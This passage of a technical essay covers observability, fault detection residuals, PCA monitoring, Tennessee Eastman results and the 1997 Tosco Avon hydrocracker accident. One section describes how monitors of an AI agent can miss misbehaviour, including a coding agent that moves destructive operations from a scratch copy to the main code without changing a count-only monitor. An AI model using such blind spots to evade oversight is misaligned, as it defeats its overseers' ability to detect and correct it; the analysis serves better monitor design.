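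| 0.101 | 2 | −0.15 °C | 20.4 °C | About 37 °C |
| 0.110 | 2 | −1.76 °C | 23.6 °C | About 4 °C |

In the middle row, the system passes Kalman's test, yet half an hour of good readings is not enough to distinguish a dangerous 20 °C difference from no difference. A 10% mismatch between the reactors would make the difference detectable. These figures also assume that the agent knows both growth rates exactly. If it knew only that they differ by 1%, and not which reactor is faster, a 0.15 °C fall in the mean would be equally consistent with either reactor being the hot one.

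The problem is worse in larger systems. Yan and colleagues studied stable networks of N parts with symmetric links and found that the largest variance in the state estimate grows roughly as e^(N/S), where S is the number of sensors. A network with more than a few dozen parts may be formally observable from a single sensor, but some patterns in its state will be too uncertain for the estimate to be useful.

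### Hidden patterns that fade and hidden patterns that grow

Suppose each reactor corrects itself, so that its deviation changes at −0.1 per minute instead of +0.1. The rank of O is still 1 and the readings still don't show the difference between the reactors, but that difference now shrinks. Deviations of ±0.5 °C fall to ±0.025 °C within 30 minutes. An agent that assumed the reactors were equal would be wrong at first and almost right half an hour later, without receiving any information about the difference.

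Textbooks call a system *detectable* if every pattern that doesn't show in its readings fades away. (Fault detectability is a different property, which concerns whether a fault changes a residual.) A hidden pattern that stays constant makes a system undetectable, as does one that grows. For example, a partly blocked coolant channel keeps heating the tube beside it. In the equations, the blockage is a state variable whose rate of change is zero. If the blockage doesn't show in the readings, the system is not detectable, and tube 37 could stay at 450 °C indefinitely, even though every tube would return to normal by itself once the channel was clear.

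Detectability ensures only that the estimate is eventually right, so a fading pattern can still take a tube past its limit if it starts large enough or fades slowly enough.

Gilbert warned in 1963 that "hidden instabilities" can damage a plant while its outputs look normal. He also showed that the usual models of his day failed to reveal them because a model that relates only inputs to outputs represents just the part of the system that is both controllable and observable. The same limit applies to an agent that learns from records. Given years of data on coolant settings and the mean temperature of the two identical reactors, it could predict the mean perfectly using a one-variable model that does not represent the difference between their temperatures.

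### Knowing the margin but not the state

An agent rarely needs the whole state. To decide about the feed, it may need only one quantity, such as how far a particular tube is below its limit. Control theorists write the wanted quantity as z = Fx, where F is a row of weights (or several rows, for several quantities). The system has *functional observability* if the readings determine z. According to Montanari, Duan and colleagues (2022), in *Functional observability and target state estimation in large-scale networks*, this holds exactly when

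rank [O; F] = rank O.

Adding F below the observability matrix must not add an independent row, so that z is a combination of what the readings already reveal. The condition predates that paper, and *Empirical Individual State Observability* (2023) credits the analysis of such combinations to Fernando and colleagues in 2010. *Unified Eigenvalue–Eigenspace Criteria for Functional Properties of Linear Systems* (Fernando, 2026) proves that it is equivalent to a condition that is easier to picture, namely that z must be the same for any two states that give the same readings. If F picks out every state variable, the condition becomes Kalman's.

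Montanari and colleagues illustrate the gain with a system of ten variables, two sensors and one target. The observability matrix has rank 9, so the sensor readings are not enough to reconstruct the full state. The missing variable does not influence any sensor, but it does not matter for the target, and an estimator that tracks only two variables recovers the target. They also applied the method to larger problems, including detecting falsified measurements in power grids.

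Wang and colleagues distinguished information for the task from information for safety. On the 100-tube reactor, we can use the test to calculate whether the mean temperature provides each. If output depends on the mean temperature, then F equals C and the mean is enough. For tube 37's margin, F has a 1 in position 37 and zeros elsewhere. Adding that row to O raises the rank from 1 to 2, so the mean does not determine the margin. Adding one thermometer on tube 37 would determine it, even though 98 patterns among the other tubes would stay hidden.

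That saving depends on knowing in advance which tube to watch. If any tube might overheat, the relevant margin is 400 °C minus the highest temperature, and no fixed weighted sum of the 100 temperatures always equals the highest one. Suppose changing the temperatures by some pattern v leaves every reading the same. Adding or subtracting enough of v would then push at least one tube over any limit. Within the linear model, weighted readings therefore determine the hottest tube's margin only if they determine the whole state. A high selector avoids this requirement because it is not linear. It outputs the highest temperature, which is enough to calculate the exact margin.

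Passing the functional test does not make the estimate accurate, for the same reason that full rank did not help the two reactors. *The Observability in Unobservable Systems* (2022) measures accuracy one variable at a time, by dividing the largest error the readings would allow in that variable by the sensor error. A small ratio means the agent can trust its estimate of that variable even if the system as a whole is unobservable.

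Engineers can also test a design without exact numbers. Montanari and colleagues draw an arrow from each variable to those it influences and, under mild conditions, require only a path from every target to some sensor. A system that passes is functionally observable for almost all values of its parameters. Identical units are among the exceptions. Suppose two reactors feed one outlet pipe with a thermometer in it. Each has a path to the sensor, but if their growth rates are equal, the difference between them still cancels in the pipe. Engineers build identical units on purpose, so this exception is common in plants even though it is mathematically rare.

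### The same decision after the same history

Many of an agent's choices are yes-or-no decisions about plants that change in steps, such as a valve opening or a pump failing. Lin and Wonham (1988), in *On observability of discrete-event systems*, worked out when a controller can make such decisions safely with partial information. In their model, there is a finite set of event types, of which the controller can forbid some (controllable) and see some (observable). It must make the same decision after any two histories that contain the same observable events in the same order.

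The designer specifies K, the set of permitted histories. K has *supervisory observability* if histories that look the same never require different decisions. Schmidt's lecture slides, *Advanced Topics in Supervisory Control for Discrete Event Systems*, give the precise condition. For any two permitted histories s and s' that look the same, and any controllable event possible after s, if K permits the event after s', it must also permit it after s.

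A reactor with four states shows how the definition works:

| State | What can happen next | New state |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | A coolant channel blocks, unseen | Blocked |
| Clear | The agent raises the feed | High output |
| Blocked | The agent raises the feed | Burst |
| High output | Nothing further | – |
| Burst | Nothing further | – |

(Burst is the forbidden state, and the table omits the starting-up of the reactor, which begins in Clear.) 

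The designer wants to permit everything except Burst, so K contains three histories: nothing happens, the channel blocks, or the agent raises the feed while the channel is clear. The agent cannot tell "nothing happened" from "the channel blocked." K permits raising the feed after the first and forbids it after the second, so K does not have supervisory observability.

*The Control of Discrete Event Systems*, a 1989 survey by Ramadge and Wonham, restates Lin and Wonham's theorem that a controller allowing exactly the histories in K exists if and only if K has supervisory observability and controllability. Controllability means that no event outside the controller's power can lead from a permitted history to a forbidden one. K is controllable here only because the channel cannot block after the agent has raised the feed. If it could, and the tube then burst, no amount of information would make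 K achievable.

For this reactor, the theorem rules out any controller that is safe and also raises the feed whenever that would be harmless. A flow sensor on the channel would make such a controller possible, because the two histories would then produce different readings. Without the sensor, an agent can still be safe by never raising the feed, since it then does not need to know whether the channel is clear.

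When K fails the test, there may be no single largest part of it that passes, as Ramadge and Wonham note. Suppose that raising the feed is dangerous only while a bypass valve is open, and that the agent can lock the valve shut but cannot see whether it is open. The agent can safely lock the valve and raise the feed, or leave the valve free and never raise the feed. Neither policy includes the other, and a policy that allowed the agent to raise the feed while leaving the valve free would be unsafe.

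Caution also has drawbacks in the paper's example, in which two vehicles share a one-way track with four sections and one of the crossings between sections has no detector. Under the computed safe policy, the second vehicle waits at the station until the first has reached the last section, and one of the stoplights is never useful.

According to Schmidt, checking a specification takes a number of steps proportional to |Y|²|X|, where |X| is the number of plant states and |Y| is the number of states in the specification. This is feasible for four plant states, but 100 tubes that can each be clear or blocked have 2¹⁰⁰ combinations, about 10³⁰, so the check is infeasible unless the designer can divide the problem into parts.

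### More observers with the same blind spot

Adding observers may not solve the problem. Ramadge and Wonham extend the theorem to several controllers that each see different events. Roughly, for every dangerous action, at least one controller that can forbid it must be able to tell that it is dangerous. If what each of those controllers has seen also fits a harmless case, none of them will intervene.

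*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026), a preliminary monograph by two Federal Reserve researchers, proves a continuous version of this result for monitors that watch an AI agent. In its model, misbehaviour pushes the agent's state steadily in some direction, and the monitors take noisy readings of the agent's attempted actions and of the resulting state. If the misbehaviour changes the attempted actions in a way the monitors measure, it shows up at the next reading. If it shows up only through the state, detection takes longer, and a controller that holds the state steady can mask it, much as the coolant control masked the two reactors. If movement in that direction appears in neither kind of reading and never spreads into anything the monitors measure, then adding monitors, sampling more often or reducing noise provides no information about it.

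One of the paper's examples is a coding agent whose monitors count destructive operations without recording their targets. The agent could switch from running these operations on a scratch copy to running the same number on the main code, and the count would not change. A single monitor that recorded the targets would detect the switch, even though adding more counters would not.

This follows easily from Kalman's rank condition. Putting ten instruments on the mean of the two reactors gives O more rows, but all of them are multiples of [1 1], so the rank stays at 1. *Resilient Monitoring of Social Dynamical Systems through Collaborative Multi-Agent Networks under Latency* (Doostmohammadian and Pequito, 2026) describes restoring a monitoring network after a failure by replacing the lost observer with one that reveals equivalent information. That equivalence makes the observer a good replacement,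 but it also means that adding it while the original still works would not raise the rank.

Nagaraj and Lee distinguish this problem from a milder one, in which the monitors measure the right quantity but share some of their errors. Averaging more monitors cannot remove the shared errors, just as it could not remove the variation common to all the reactor's tubes. Detection is slow in this case but still possible.

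The blindness result assumes that misbehaviour changes only the average of the readings and not their spread. Real faults may break this assumption. If overheating also made tube 37's temperature fluctuate more, the mean would fluctuate slightly more too, and a patient observer might notice.

### What linear and finite models leave out

Linear equations describe a plant only near its normal operating point. Reactions usually speed up more and more steeply as they get hotter, which can make a hidden difference between the reactors show up in their mean temperature. Suppose each reactor's growth rate rises by 1% for every degree above normal and falls by 1% for every degree below. After 30 minutes, the reactors that started at ±0.5 °C are at about +11.1 and −9.2 °C, and the mean has risen by about 1 °C. This rise is a real warning, but it comes late, and an agent that interprets it as slight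 warming in both reactors will give both a little more coolant.

For nonlinear plants, engineers can estimate a Gramian by simulation. *Empirical Observability Gramian for Stochastic Observability of Nonlinear Systems* (2020) describes the method, in which engineers move each state variable slightly up and then slightly down, run the model both times, and compare the outputs. The estimate holds only near the simulated states, and any errors in the model also affect the estimate.

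Kalman's test also assumes that the agent knows every input, but leaks, fouling and impure feed are inputs that nobody records. *Strong Functional Observability and Strong Functional Detectability* (2026) extends functional observability to linear systems with unknown inputs and gives conditions under which a stable estimator exists. Those conditions are stricter because the readings must determine the quantity of interest whatever the unknown inputs are.

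Finite models of the kind Lin and Wonham used keep the order of events but leave out their timing and probability. They rule out the same controllers whether a channel blocks every week or once in a thousand years, and whether a blockage takes a minute or a month to do harm. An agent that has to act needs the timing and probabilities, and a rule for weighing them. Both kinds of model also contain only the variables and events that someone thought to include. If the four-state reactor had no Blocked state, its specification would pass the test, and raising the feed would look safe after every history.

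## Detecting a fault and finding where it is

If a plant's readings no longer fit a healthy plant, an operator can know that something is wrong without reconstructing the plant's full state. *Fault Diagnosis in Dynamical Systems* (Sheikhi, Gleizer and colleagues, 2026) separates three tasks. Detection establishes that a fault has occurred, isolation identifies which fault it is and where, and estimation measures its size.

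All three start from a *residual*, the difference between a measurement and what a model of the healthy system predicts. In the survey's simplest example, a healthy system obeys y' + y = u, where u is a known input and y is the measured output. The residual r = y' + y − u is then zero for any input and becomes nonzero when a fault breaks the equation. Sheikhi and colleagues require that a residual stay at zero under ordinary disturbances but become nonzero when the fault occurs.

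In practice, residuals are never exactly zero, because sensors are noisy and models are approximate. Engineers therefore measure how far a residual gets from zero in healthy operation and set a threshold beyond that range. Lowering the threshold catches smaller faults but causes more false alarms. With several residuals, seeing which ones exceed their thresholds helps engineers identify the fault.

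### A signature table for the reactor

Suppose that each of the 100 tubes has one thermometer, that a meter measures the total coolant flow, and that the agent knows the pump's speed. Three things can go wrong. The coolant channel beside tube 37 can block, the thermometer on tube 37 can start to read 100 degrees too high, or the pump can wear and deliver less coolant than its speed implies. An engineer defines three residuals:

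- r₁ is the measured coolant flow minus the flow predicted from the pump's speed.
- r₂ is tube 37's reading minus the median of all the tubes.
- r₃ is the median minus the temperature predicted from the feed rate and the pump's speed.

A *fault signature table* has a 1 wherever a fault pushes a residual over its threshold.

| Fault | r₁ | r₂ | r₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Channel 37 is blocked | 0 | 1 | 0 |
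| Thermometer 37 reads high | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| The pump is worn | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The blockage leaves r₁ at zero because, as before, the total flow stays the same. Each fault changes at least one residual, so all three have *fault detectability*. The worn pump also has *fault isolability* because no other fault has the same pattern. The blocked channel and the bad thermometer have identical rows, so the agent cannot tell a dangerous tube from a harmless instrument error.

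A second thermometer on tube 37 distinguishes a blocked channel from a bad thermometer by adding two residuals. The first thermometer's reading minus the second's (r₄) exceeds its threshold only if one of the two thermometers is wrong. The second's reading minus the median (r₅) responds to a blockage but not to a fault in the first thermometer. A blocked channel then gives the pattern 0 1 0 0 1, and a fault in the first thermometer gives 0 1 0 1 0. A fault in the second gives a third pattern, 0 0 0 1 1.

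Both new residuals are useful. *Are Diagnostic Concepts Within the Reach of LLMs?* (Sztyber-Betley, Chanthery and colleagues, 2025) defines one fault as isolable from another if some test responds to the first and not to the second. With r₄ but not r₅, the bad thermometer would be isolable from the blockage, but not the reverse. The only sign of a blockage would be that r₄ did not respond, and r₄ might also not respond to a thermometer error just large enough to trigger r₂. *Graph-Theoretic Analysis of Residual Generation Under Computational Constraints* (Åslund, 2026) shows that this one-way isolability also arises when the method of computing residuals rules out some of the possible tests.

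Åslund's worked example also shows why larger combinations of tests tend to be better at detecting faults but worse at isolating them. Two residuals respond to the same fault, and each has a noise variance of 3. Their errors partly cancel, so their average has a variance of 1 and can reveal a smaller fault. Adding the one remaining equation in the model would bring in more data, but the result would also respond to a second fault.

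The pattern is harder to read when there are several faults at once. Sztyber-Betley and colleagues use a standard teaching circuit of three multipliers and two adders, in which one of the two outputs is wrong. The residuals leave four minimal explanations, which are one particular broken multiplier, one particular broken adder, or either of two pairs of broken parts. Distinguishing between these requires a measurement inside the circuit.

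### Monitoring by principal components

Writing equations for every part of a large plant takes a lot of work. *Principal component analysis* (PCA) instead learns from past data how the readings of a healthy plant vary together. Sun and Qin (2018), in *Maximizing Fault Detectability with Closed-Loop Control*, set out the usual method. Let x be a list of m readings, each with its normal value subtracted and usually rescaled to a common spread. The matrix P has m rows and l columns, and its columns are the l independent directions in which healthy readings vary most. The product PPᵀx is the part of x that lies along those directions, and (I − PPᵀ)x is the remainder, where I is the identity matrix. Two statistics summarise the two parts:

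T² = xᵀPΛ⁻¹Pᵀx and SPE = ‖(I − PPᵀ)x‖².

Here Λ is a diagonal matrix containing the healthy variance along each of the l directions, and SPE is the squared prediction error. T² is large when the plant moves unusually far in a familiar direction, and SPE is large when readings that normally move together stop doing so. The monitor raises an alarm if T² exceeds a limit τ² or SPE exceeds a limit δ².

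In the reactor example, as before, the variation that all tubes share is 3 °C and each tube's own variation is 2 °C. The tubes mostly rise and fall together, so one direction is enough, and every entry of P is 1/10. T² is the square of the number of standard deviations between the mean tube temperature and its normal value, and SPE is the sum of the squared differences between each tube's temperature and the mean. In healthy operation, SPE averages 396 and exceeds its limit of about 539 only 1% of the time. Tube 37 at 450 °C adds 9,900 to SPE but only about 0.1 to T², whose limit at the same level is 6.6. If every tube were 10 °C too hot, T² would rise by 11 and SPE would not change.

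In 1998, Dunia and Qin, in *A unified geometric approach to process and sensor fault identification and reconstruction*, worked out which faults this kind of monitoring can detect. They describe a fault by a direction ξ, a vector of length 1 that gives the pattern of readings it disturbs, and a size f. The faulty readings are x = x* + fξ, where x* is what the readings would have been without the fault. SPE is certain to detect the fault if

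f > 2δ / ‖(I − PPᵀ)ξ‖,

where δ is the square root of the SPE limit. The denominator is the share of the fault's pattern that falls outside the familiar directions. The 2 allows for the worst case. The remainder of a healthy reading can have a length of up to δ and can point against the fault, so the fault must contribute more than 2δ to leave more than δ.

For one hot tube, the denominator is √0.99 and δ is about 23 °C, so SPE is certain to detect any tube that is more than about 47 °C too hot. This condition is sufficient but not necessary, since SPE exceeds its limit in about half of readings when a tube is only 12 °C too hot. If every tube is too hot by the same amount, the denominator is zero and SPE cannot detect the fault, however large it is. A second paper by Dunia and Qin, *Subspace Approach to Multidimensional Fault Identification and Reconstruction* (1998), extends the analysis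 to faults that disturb the readings in several directions and also gives conditions for isolating them.

### How a single statistic loses the location

An SPE of 10,300 shows that the reactor is faulty, but it would be the same if tube 62 were hot instead of tube 37. The program that computes the SPE also computes each tube's contribution to it, which is about 9,800 for tube 37 and about 5 for every other tube. If the program sends the agent only the total, the agent can't tell which of the 100 tubes is faulty. Sending the three largest contributions along with the total would fix this and require almost no extra data or computation.

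Contributions are harder to interpret in a plant whose parts feed one another, because heat and material carry the disturbance downstream and the variable with the largest contribution may be a symptom rather than the cause. The method in *Graph Autoencoder for Process Monitoring* (2026) therefore starts from every variable whose contribution is too large and uses a learned map of cause and effect to trace the disturbance back to its likely sources. Training penalised departures from a map drawn by experts, so the learned map's agreement with the known workings of the plant is weak evidence of what the method could learn from data alone.

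*Spatiotemporal Graph Neural Networks for Fault Detection and Structural Learning* (Ammar Khodja, Voisin and colleagues, 2026) tested a network that had no such help. The network learned how strongly each sensor's readings bear on every other's. Other researchers had assumed that such links reflect the plant's physical connections. The paper compared the links with 22 pairs of variables known to be connected. None of the network's ten strongest links was among the 22, whereas four of the top ten from ordinary correlation were. The network still detected many of the plant's faults well. An agent that uses such a detector's internal links to find a fault's cause could easily look in the wrong place.

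### How a controller hides a fault

Most plants have feedback controllers that hold temperatures, pressures and levels at chosen values, called setpoints. A controller that works well removes the evidence of a fault from the variable that operators watch most closely.

Suppose a controller holds the reactor at 350 °C by adjusting a coolant valve, which is normally 40% open. The heat removed is proportional to kv(T − T_c), where k measures how well the cooling surfaces conduct heat, v is the valve opening, T is the reactor's temperature and T_c is the coolant's. As dirt slowly builds up on the surfaces, k falls, and the controller has to raise v in proportion to 1/k to keep T constant.

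| Cooling ability lost | Valve opening | Reactor temperature |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 350 °C |
| 20% | 50% | 350 °C |
| 50% | 80% | 350 °C |
| 60% | 100% | 350 °C |
| More than 60% | 100% | Rising |

The controller keeps the temperature normal until the valve is fully open, after which it can no longer compensate. An agent that sees only the temperature might raise the feed when the valve is 95% open. A residual that compares the valve opening with the opening expected at the current feed rate would have shown the problem when the valve reached 50%. Residuals should therefore include valve positions as well as measurements. Lecture slides by Ahmed (2024) list this masking as a weakness of simple alarm limits, since a controller can keep a signal in its normal range while the process is faulty.

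Valve positions are imperfect evidence of a fault, because a controller also moves its valve in response to noise. Sun and Qin simulated a fault that shifted the valve's average position in a small control loop. Nearly half of the faulty samples were indistinguishable from healthy ones when the usual controller was running, but all of them were distinguishable when the controller's response was switched off. How well a monitor can detect a fault therefore depends partly on how the controller is tuned.

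### The Tennessee Eastman plant

Researchers compare detection methods on the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated chemical plant that Downs and Vogel of the Eastman Chemical Company published in 1993. The plant has a reactor, a condenser, a separator, a compressor and a stripper, and it turns four reactants into two products through reactions that give off heat. According to Ammar Khodja and colleagues, a monitor receives 52 variables: 22 continuous measurements, 19 chemical analyses and 11 settings that the controllers adjust. The usual data contain 20 or 21 faults, each beginning eight hours into a run.

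PCA detects faults reasonably well on average. *Explainability* (2021) reports detection rates (the share of samples taken during a fault that exceed the limit) of 62% for T² and 75% for SPE. The best of the eight methods in *Graph Autoencoder for Process Monitoring* had a detection rate of 82% and raised false alarms on 6% of healthy samples.

Three faults have been hard to detect with nearly every method. Fault 3 is a step change in the temperature of feed D, and fault 9 is a random variation in the same temperature. In fault 15, the valve for the condenser's cooling water sticks. *Hierarchical Deep Recurrent Neural Network based Method for Fault Detection and Diagnosis* (2020) notes that several earlier studies called the three faults unobservable or difficult to diagnose. In *Second-Order Component Analysis for Fault Detection* (2021), PCA missed 94% of the samples from fault 15, and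 the three other methods tested did no better. The table gives detection rates, with the false-alarm rate from the same run in brackets.

| Method | Fault 3 | Fault 9 | Fault 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCA, in *Second-Order Component Analysis for Fault Detection* | – | – | 5.8% (1.9%) |
| Plain autoencoder, in *Graph Autoencoder for Process Monitoring* | 6.5% (4.4%) | 7.9% (6.9%) | 9.1% (3.8%) |
| Best of eight methods, in *Graph Autoencoder for Process Monitoring* | 17.9% (12.9%) | 16.8% (5.1%) | 21.9% (4.5%) |

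An autoencoder is a neural network that learns to reproduce healthy readings and reproduces faulty ones badly. The newest rates are two or three times the older ones, but false alarms offset part of the gain. On fault 3, the best method raised an alarm in 17.9% of faulty samples and 12.9% of healthy ones, so an alarm is very weak evidence of the fault. Ammar Khodja and colleagues' method scored 0.500, 0.537 and 0.519 on the three faults, on a measure where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1.

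They also report that most comparisons leave these faults out. Leaving them out raised their own average from 0.77 to 0.82. A plant manager who reads only the average from such a comparison will not learn that the monitor cannot detect certain faults.

Faults 3 and 9 may be so hard to detect because none of the 52 variables is the temperature of feed D, so a monitor has to infer it from faint effects elsewhere. But a missing sensor does not always hide a fault. The plant also has no sensor for the temperature of feed C, yet the best method detected random changes in it in 88% of samples.

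Feedback probably explains other gaps. *Fault Detection and Identification using Bayesian Recurrent Neural Networks* (2019) sorts the plant's faults by how well the control system handles them, and argues that operators should be told about a disturbance even if the controllers bring the plant back under control. Fault 5, a step in the temperature of the condenser's cooling water, seems to be one such case. Six of the eight methods in the 2026 comparison detected it in only 27% to 37% of samples, and the other two in 99.9%. All eight received the controller settings as inputs. *A Generalized Probabilistic Monitoring Model with Both Random and Sequential Data* (2022) traced fault 5 to four variables, two of which were controller settings, including the one for the condenser's cooling water.

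Preparing the data can also remove this evidence. On fault 4, a step in the temperature of the reactor's cooling water, three of the eight methods detected more than 99% of samples, but the program by Ammar Khodja and colleagues scored only 0.515. A likely reason is that it subtracts the average of each stretch of 50 readings from those readings. If a controller has moved a valve to a new position and left it there, the subtraction erases the change.

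*High-Dimensional Statistical Process Control via Manifold Fitting and Learning* (2025) describes the published experiment closest to the 100 tubes. The experiment ran ten copies of the plant and put a weak fault in only one. PCA on the combined data detected none of the faults. Three methods that allow for curved relationships between variables did better, which the paper attributes to the plant's many feedback loops.

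### Detecting a fault in time

Some faults can be detected only over many readings, because the shift they cause is too weak to notice in one. A *cumulative sum* reveals such a shift by adding up the small departures from normal. Bin Shams, Budman and Duever, in *Fault detection using CUSUM based techniques*, used it to detect three Tennessee Eastman faults that earlier methods had missed, though "with significant delay".

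For systems that change in steps, *Diagnosability of Discrete-Event Systems* (Sampath et al., 1995) gives the standard definition of an acceptable delay. A fault is *diagnosable* if there is a fixed number n such that, once the fault and any n further events have happened, every history that fits the observations contains the fault. Suppose an agent polls the reactor every minute and receives only "mean normal" or "mean high". If channel 37 can stay blocked while the mean remains normal, an endless run with the blockage looks the same as one without it, so no n is large enough. If each poll also reads a flow switch on channel 37, the next poll reveals the blockage and n = 1.

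Diagnosability guarantees only that the agent will eventually detect the fault. The agent could still raise the feed before then. Diagnosability also measures the delay in events, but the damage to a hot tube depends on elapsed time. The relevant limit is the *process safety time*, the time between the start of a fault and the harm it causes if nothing is done. The time needed to detect the fault, decide and act, plus the time the plant takes to respond, must be shorter than the process safety time.

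Suppose that after channel 37 blocks, the tube heats by 5 °C a minute from 350 °C and bursts at 500 °C, so the process safety time is 30 minutes. With one reading a minute, how soon the fault can be detected depends heavily on which evidence is used.

| Evidence | When it reveals the fault | Time left before the burst |
|---|---|---|
| Tube 37 minus the median, with an alarm at 8.4 °C | After about 2 minutes | 28 minutes |
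| SPE for all the tubes | Probably by 3 minutes, certainly by 10 | 20 to 27 minutes |
| Cumulative sum of the mean | After about 50 minutes | None |

The last row favors the mean by assuming that the sum starts at the moment of the blockage and that the tubes' shared variation is independent from one minute to the next. Even so, the sum takes about 50 minutes to move three standard deviations from normal, which is 20 minutes after the tube bursts. A test that showed only that the mean eventually reveals the fault would therefore be falsely reassuring.

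The usable time is often shorter than the process safety time. *Failure Detection in Chemical Processes Using Symbolic Machine Learning* (Amblard, Groll and colleagues, 2026) describes how a reaction that loses its cooling heats itself until nobody can bring it back under control. The agent has to act before that point, which comes earlier than the burst. Slow instruments shorten the usable time further. In the Tennessee Eastman plant, an analyser samples the product every 15 minutes and takes another 15 to give a result, so a change can go unreported for half an hour.

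### When the location does not matter

An agent doesn't need to isolate a fault if one action is safe for every fault that fits the pattern. With the first three residuals, it cannot tell a blocked channel from a faulty thermometer, but in both cases it should refuse to raise the feed. Cutting the feed to the whole reactor would also protect tube 37, even if no one knew which tube was hot. But this would lose production unnecessarily if only the thermometer was faulty, so isolating the fault may still be worthwhile.

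The agent must isolate a fault when different faults need different responses. If the reactor had one spare cooling line that could serve a single tube, the agent would have to know which tube to connect. Raising the pump speed might be the right response to a worn pump, but it would do little for a tube whose channel is completely blocked.

If the available residuals cannot distinguish the faults, a small deliberate change to the plant sometimes can. A brief increase in coolant would lower the reading if the tube is really hot and coolant still reaches it, but not if the thermometer is stuck at 450 °C. Sheikhi and colleagues call this active diagnosis. They consider it promising but underexplored, partly because the best test inputs are hard to compute. The direction of the change also matters, because adding coolant is a fairly safe test on this reactor, whereas raising the feed to see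 how tube 37 responds could burst the tube.

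## Accidents in which plant-wide readings hid a local condition

Detecting a fault protects a plant only if someone believes the reading and acts on it in time. In three well-documented accidents, each with human operators in charge, a reading that could have prompted the operators to stop did not do so. This can happen in three ways, each with its own remedy. If the plant has no instrument to take the reading, it needs a new sensor. If an instrument takes the reading but the control room does not display it, the plant needs a better display. If the control room displays the reading but the operators discount it, they need a firm rule about doubtful readings.

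### Tosco Avon, 1997

A hydrocracker breaks heavy oil into lighter fuels by reacting it with hydrogen over a catalyst. The reaction gives off heat, and heat speeds it up. In the hydrocracker at Tosco's Avon refinery in Martinez, California, a rise of 20 °F (11 °C) almost doubled the reaction rate. The US Environmental Protection Agency gives the fullest account of the accident there (EPA, 1998). The unit's second stage had three parallel reactors, each with five catalyst beds, and operators cooled the beds by injecting cold hydrogen between them. Each reactor had 96 internal thermocouples, but the control room received readings from only 40. Operators could see the other 56 readings only at a panel underneath the reactor.

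On 21 January 1997, a problem upstream let nitrogen compounds into the second stage, where they poisoned the catalyst. By late morning, Reactor 3's inlet and outlet were at the same temperature. That evening the operators were slowly warming the beds to drive off the nitrogen, so they expected a sluggish reactor.

At 7:34 pm, one thermocouple at the outlet of Bed 4 rose from 628 to 823 °F (331 to 439 °C) in 40 seconds. The table gives temperatures in °F from the data logger, the computer that displayed and stored the 40 readings.

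| Time (pm) | Bed 4 outlet, point 2 | Bed 5 inlet | Highest Bed 5 outlet reading | Reactor outlet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7:33:20 | 628 | 637 | 657 | 641 |
| 7:34:00 | 823 | 721 | 657 | 641 |
| 7:34:20 | 732 | 860 | 657 | 641 |
| 7:36:00 | 637 | 633 | 650 | 650 |
| 7:37:00 | 637 | 661 | 681 | 659 |
| 7:38:20 | 637 | 661 | 1,256 (another point at 0) | 702 |
| 7:39:00 | 637 | 648 | 889 (three points at 0) | 983 |
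| 7:39:40 | 637 | 656 | All four points at 0 | 0 |

The pipe leaving Reactor 3 burst at about 7:41:20, roughly seven minutes after the first high reading. The explosion killed one operator and injured 46 other people.

Missing data was only part of the problem. An alarm sounded for the high temperatures at Bed 4 and Bed 5. The emergency procedure, posted on the control board, required the operators to depressurise the reactors immediately if any point exceeded 800 °F (427 °C) or rose 50 °F above normal. Depressurising slows the reaction by lowering the hydrogen pressure. According to the operator at the control board, everyone in the room had the authority to do it, but nobody did until after the explosion.

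The operators doubted that the temperatures were real, and much of what they could see supported that doubt. The other four Bed 4 outlet points in the control room stayed normal. One of them, in the centre of the bed, was the only Bed 4 outlet point on the paper strip chart, so the chart looked normal too. The cooling valve above Bed 5 opened fully, and within two minutes both alarming readings had returned to normal. But the heat had already moved down into Bed 5. The valve responded only to a single thermocouple at the top of that bed, so it could not respond to the rising temperatures at the bottom. One operator, worried that the reactor was getting too cold, then closed the valve by hand for a minute or two. EPA calculated that this probably did not change the outcome, because cooling Bed 5 back to normal would have taken at least three times the maximum flow of cold hydrogen.

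The misleading plant-wide reading was the flow of fresh "make-up" hydrogen to the whole second stage. A runaway reaction should consume more hydrogen, but this flow fell, reaching zero by 7:37. The extreme heat was producing methane, which raised the pressure in the gas loop, and the make-up valve closed because it was set to hold that pressure constant. Abhari and Tomlinson (2023), in *Seven minutes to failure*, write that the operators took the falling flow as a sign that the catalyst was still inactive. EPA reports only that the falling flow confused them. The readings from a hydrogen purity analyser looked normal, but they were seven minutes old. The analyser's alarm went off at 7:41:26, a few seconds after the explosion.

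The data logger made things worse by recording 0 both for a failed thermocouple and for any temperature above 1,400 °F (760 °C). A reading of 0 was therefore compatible with both a harmless instrument fault and a reactor about to burst its pipe. The operators did not know that 0 could mean a high temperature. They had good reason to suspect a fault, because until the day before they had been using a newer monitoring system on which more than half the points kept dropping to 0. Tests after the accident also showed that a point's alarm cleared once its temperature passed 1,400 °F, and that one active alarm could stop others from sounding.

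Averaging the readings would have hidden even more. If the other four Bed 4 outlet points were still at their values from half an hour earlier, the mean of all five at 7:34:00 was about 670 °F, within the normal operating range of 650 to 690 °F. A different aggregate, the average temperature rise across the bed, would have given a warning, because it would have been about 48 °F, over its limit of 40 °F. At 7:39:00 the four Bed 5 outlet readings were 0, 0, 0 and 889 °F. A program that averaged them would have reported 222 °F, when the true mean was at least 1,270 °F.

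The operators sent a colleague to the panel under the reactor to settle their doubts. In 1996 the refinery's engineers had found that the hottest points in the second stage were among those that could be read only at such panels. Operators had asked for the readings in the control room, but managers refused because of the cost and told them to "just live with it". The man at the panel, who was the one killed in the accident, radioed back at about 7:39. The board operator thought he heard "1250" through the static but was not sure, so two more operators went out to check.

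Past experience also discouraged the operators from depressurising. It stopped production, and Abhari and Tomlinson put the recovery time at about two days. Depressurising in July 1992 had started a grass fire at the flare. In March 1996 and two days before the accident, operators had brought temperatures of about 1,000 °F under control without depressurising.

Tosco later installed a system that depressurises the reactors automatically, rather than leaving the decision to operators, if any point rises 50 °F above normal or if two points exceed 800 °F within ten minutes of each other. The recorded temperatures would have met the first condition at 7:34:00 and the second at 7:34:20. *Hydrocracker Reactor Temperature Runaway* (Marsh, 2023) also recommends automatic depressurising, because temperatures in a runaway can rise by 50 °C or more a minute.

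### Texas City, 2005

On 23 March 2005, operators at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, were restarting a 170-foot distillation tower after maintenance. They pumped liquid in for about three hours without letting any out. The tower overflowed, and the resulting explosion killed 15 people and injured 180. The US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board, or CSB, published its final report in 2007.

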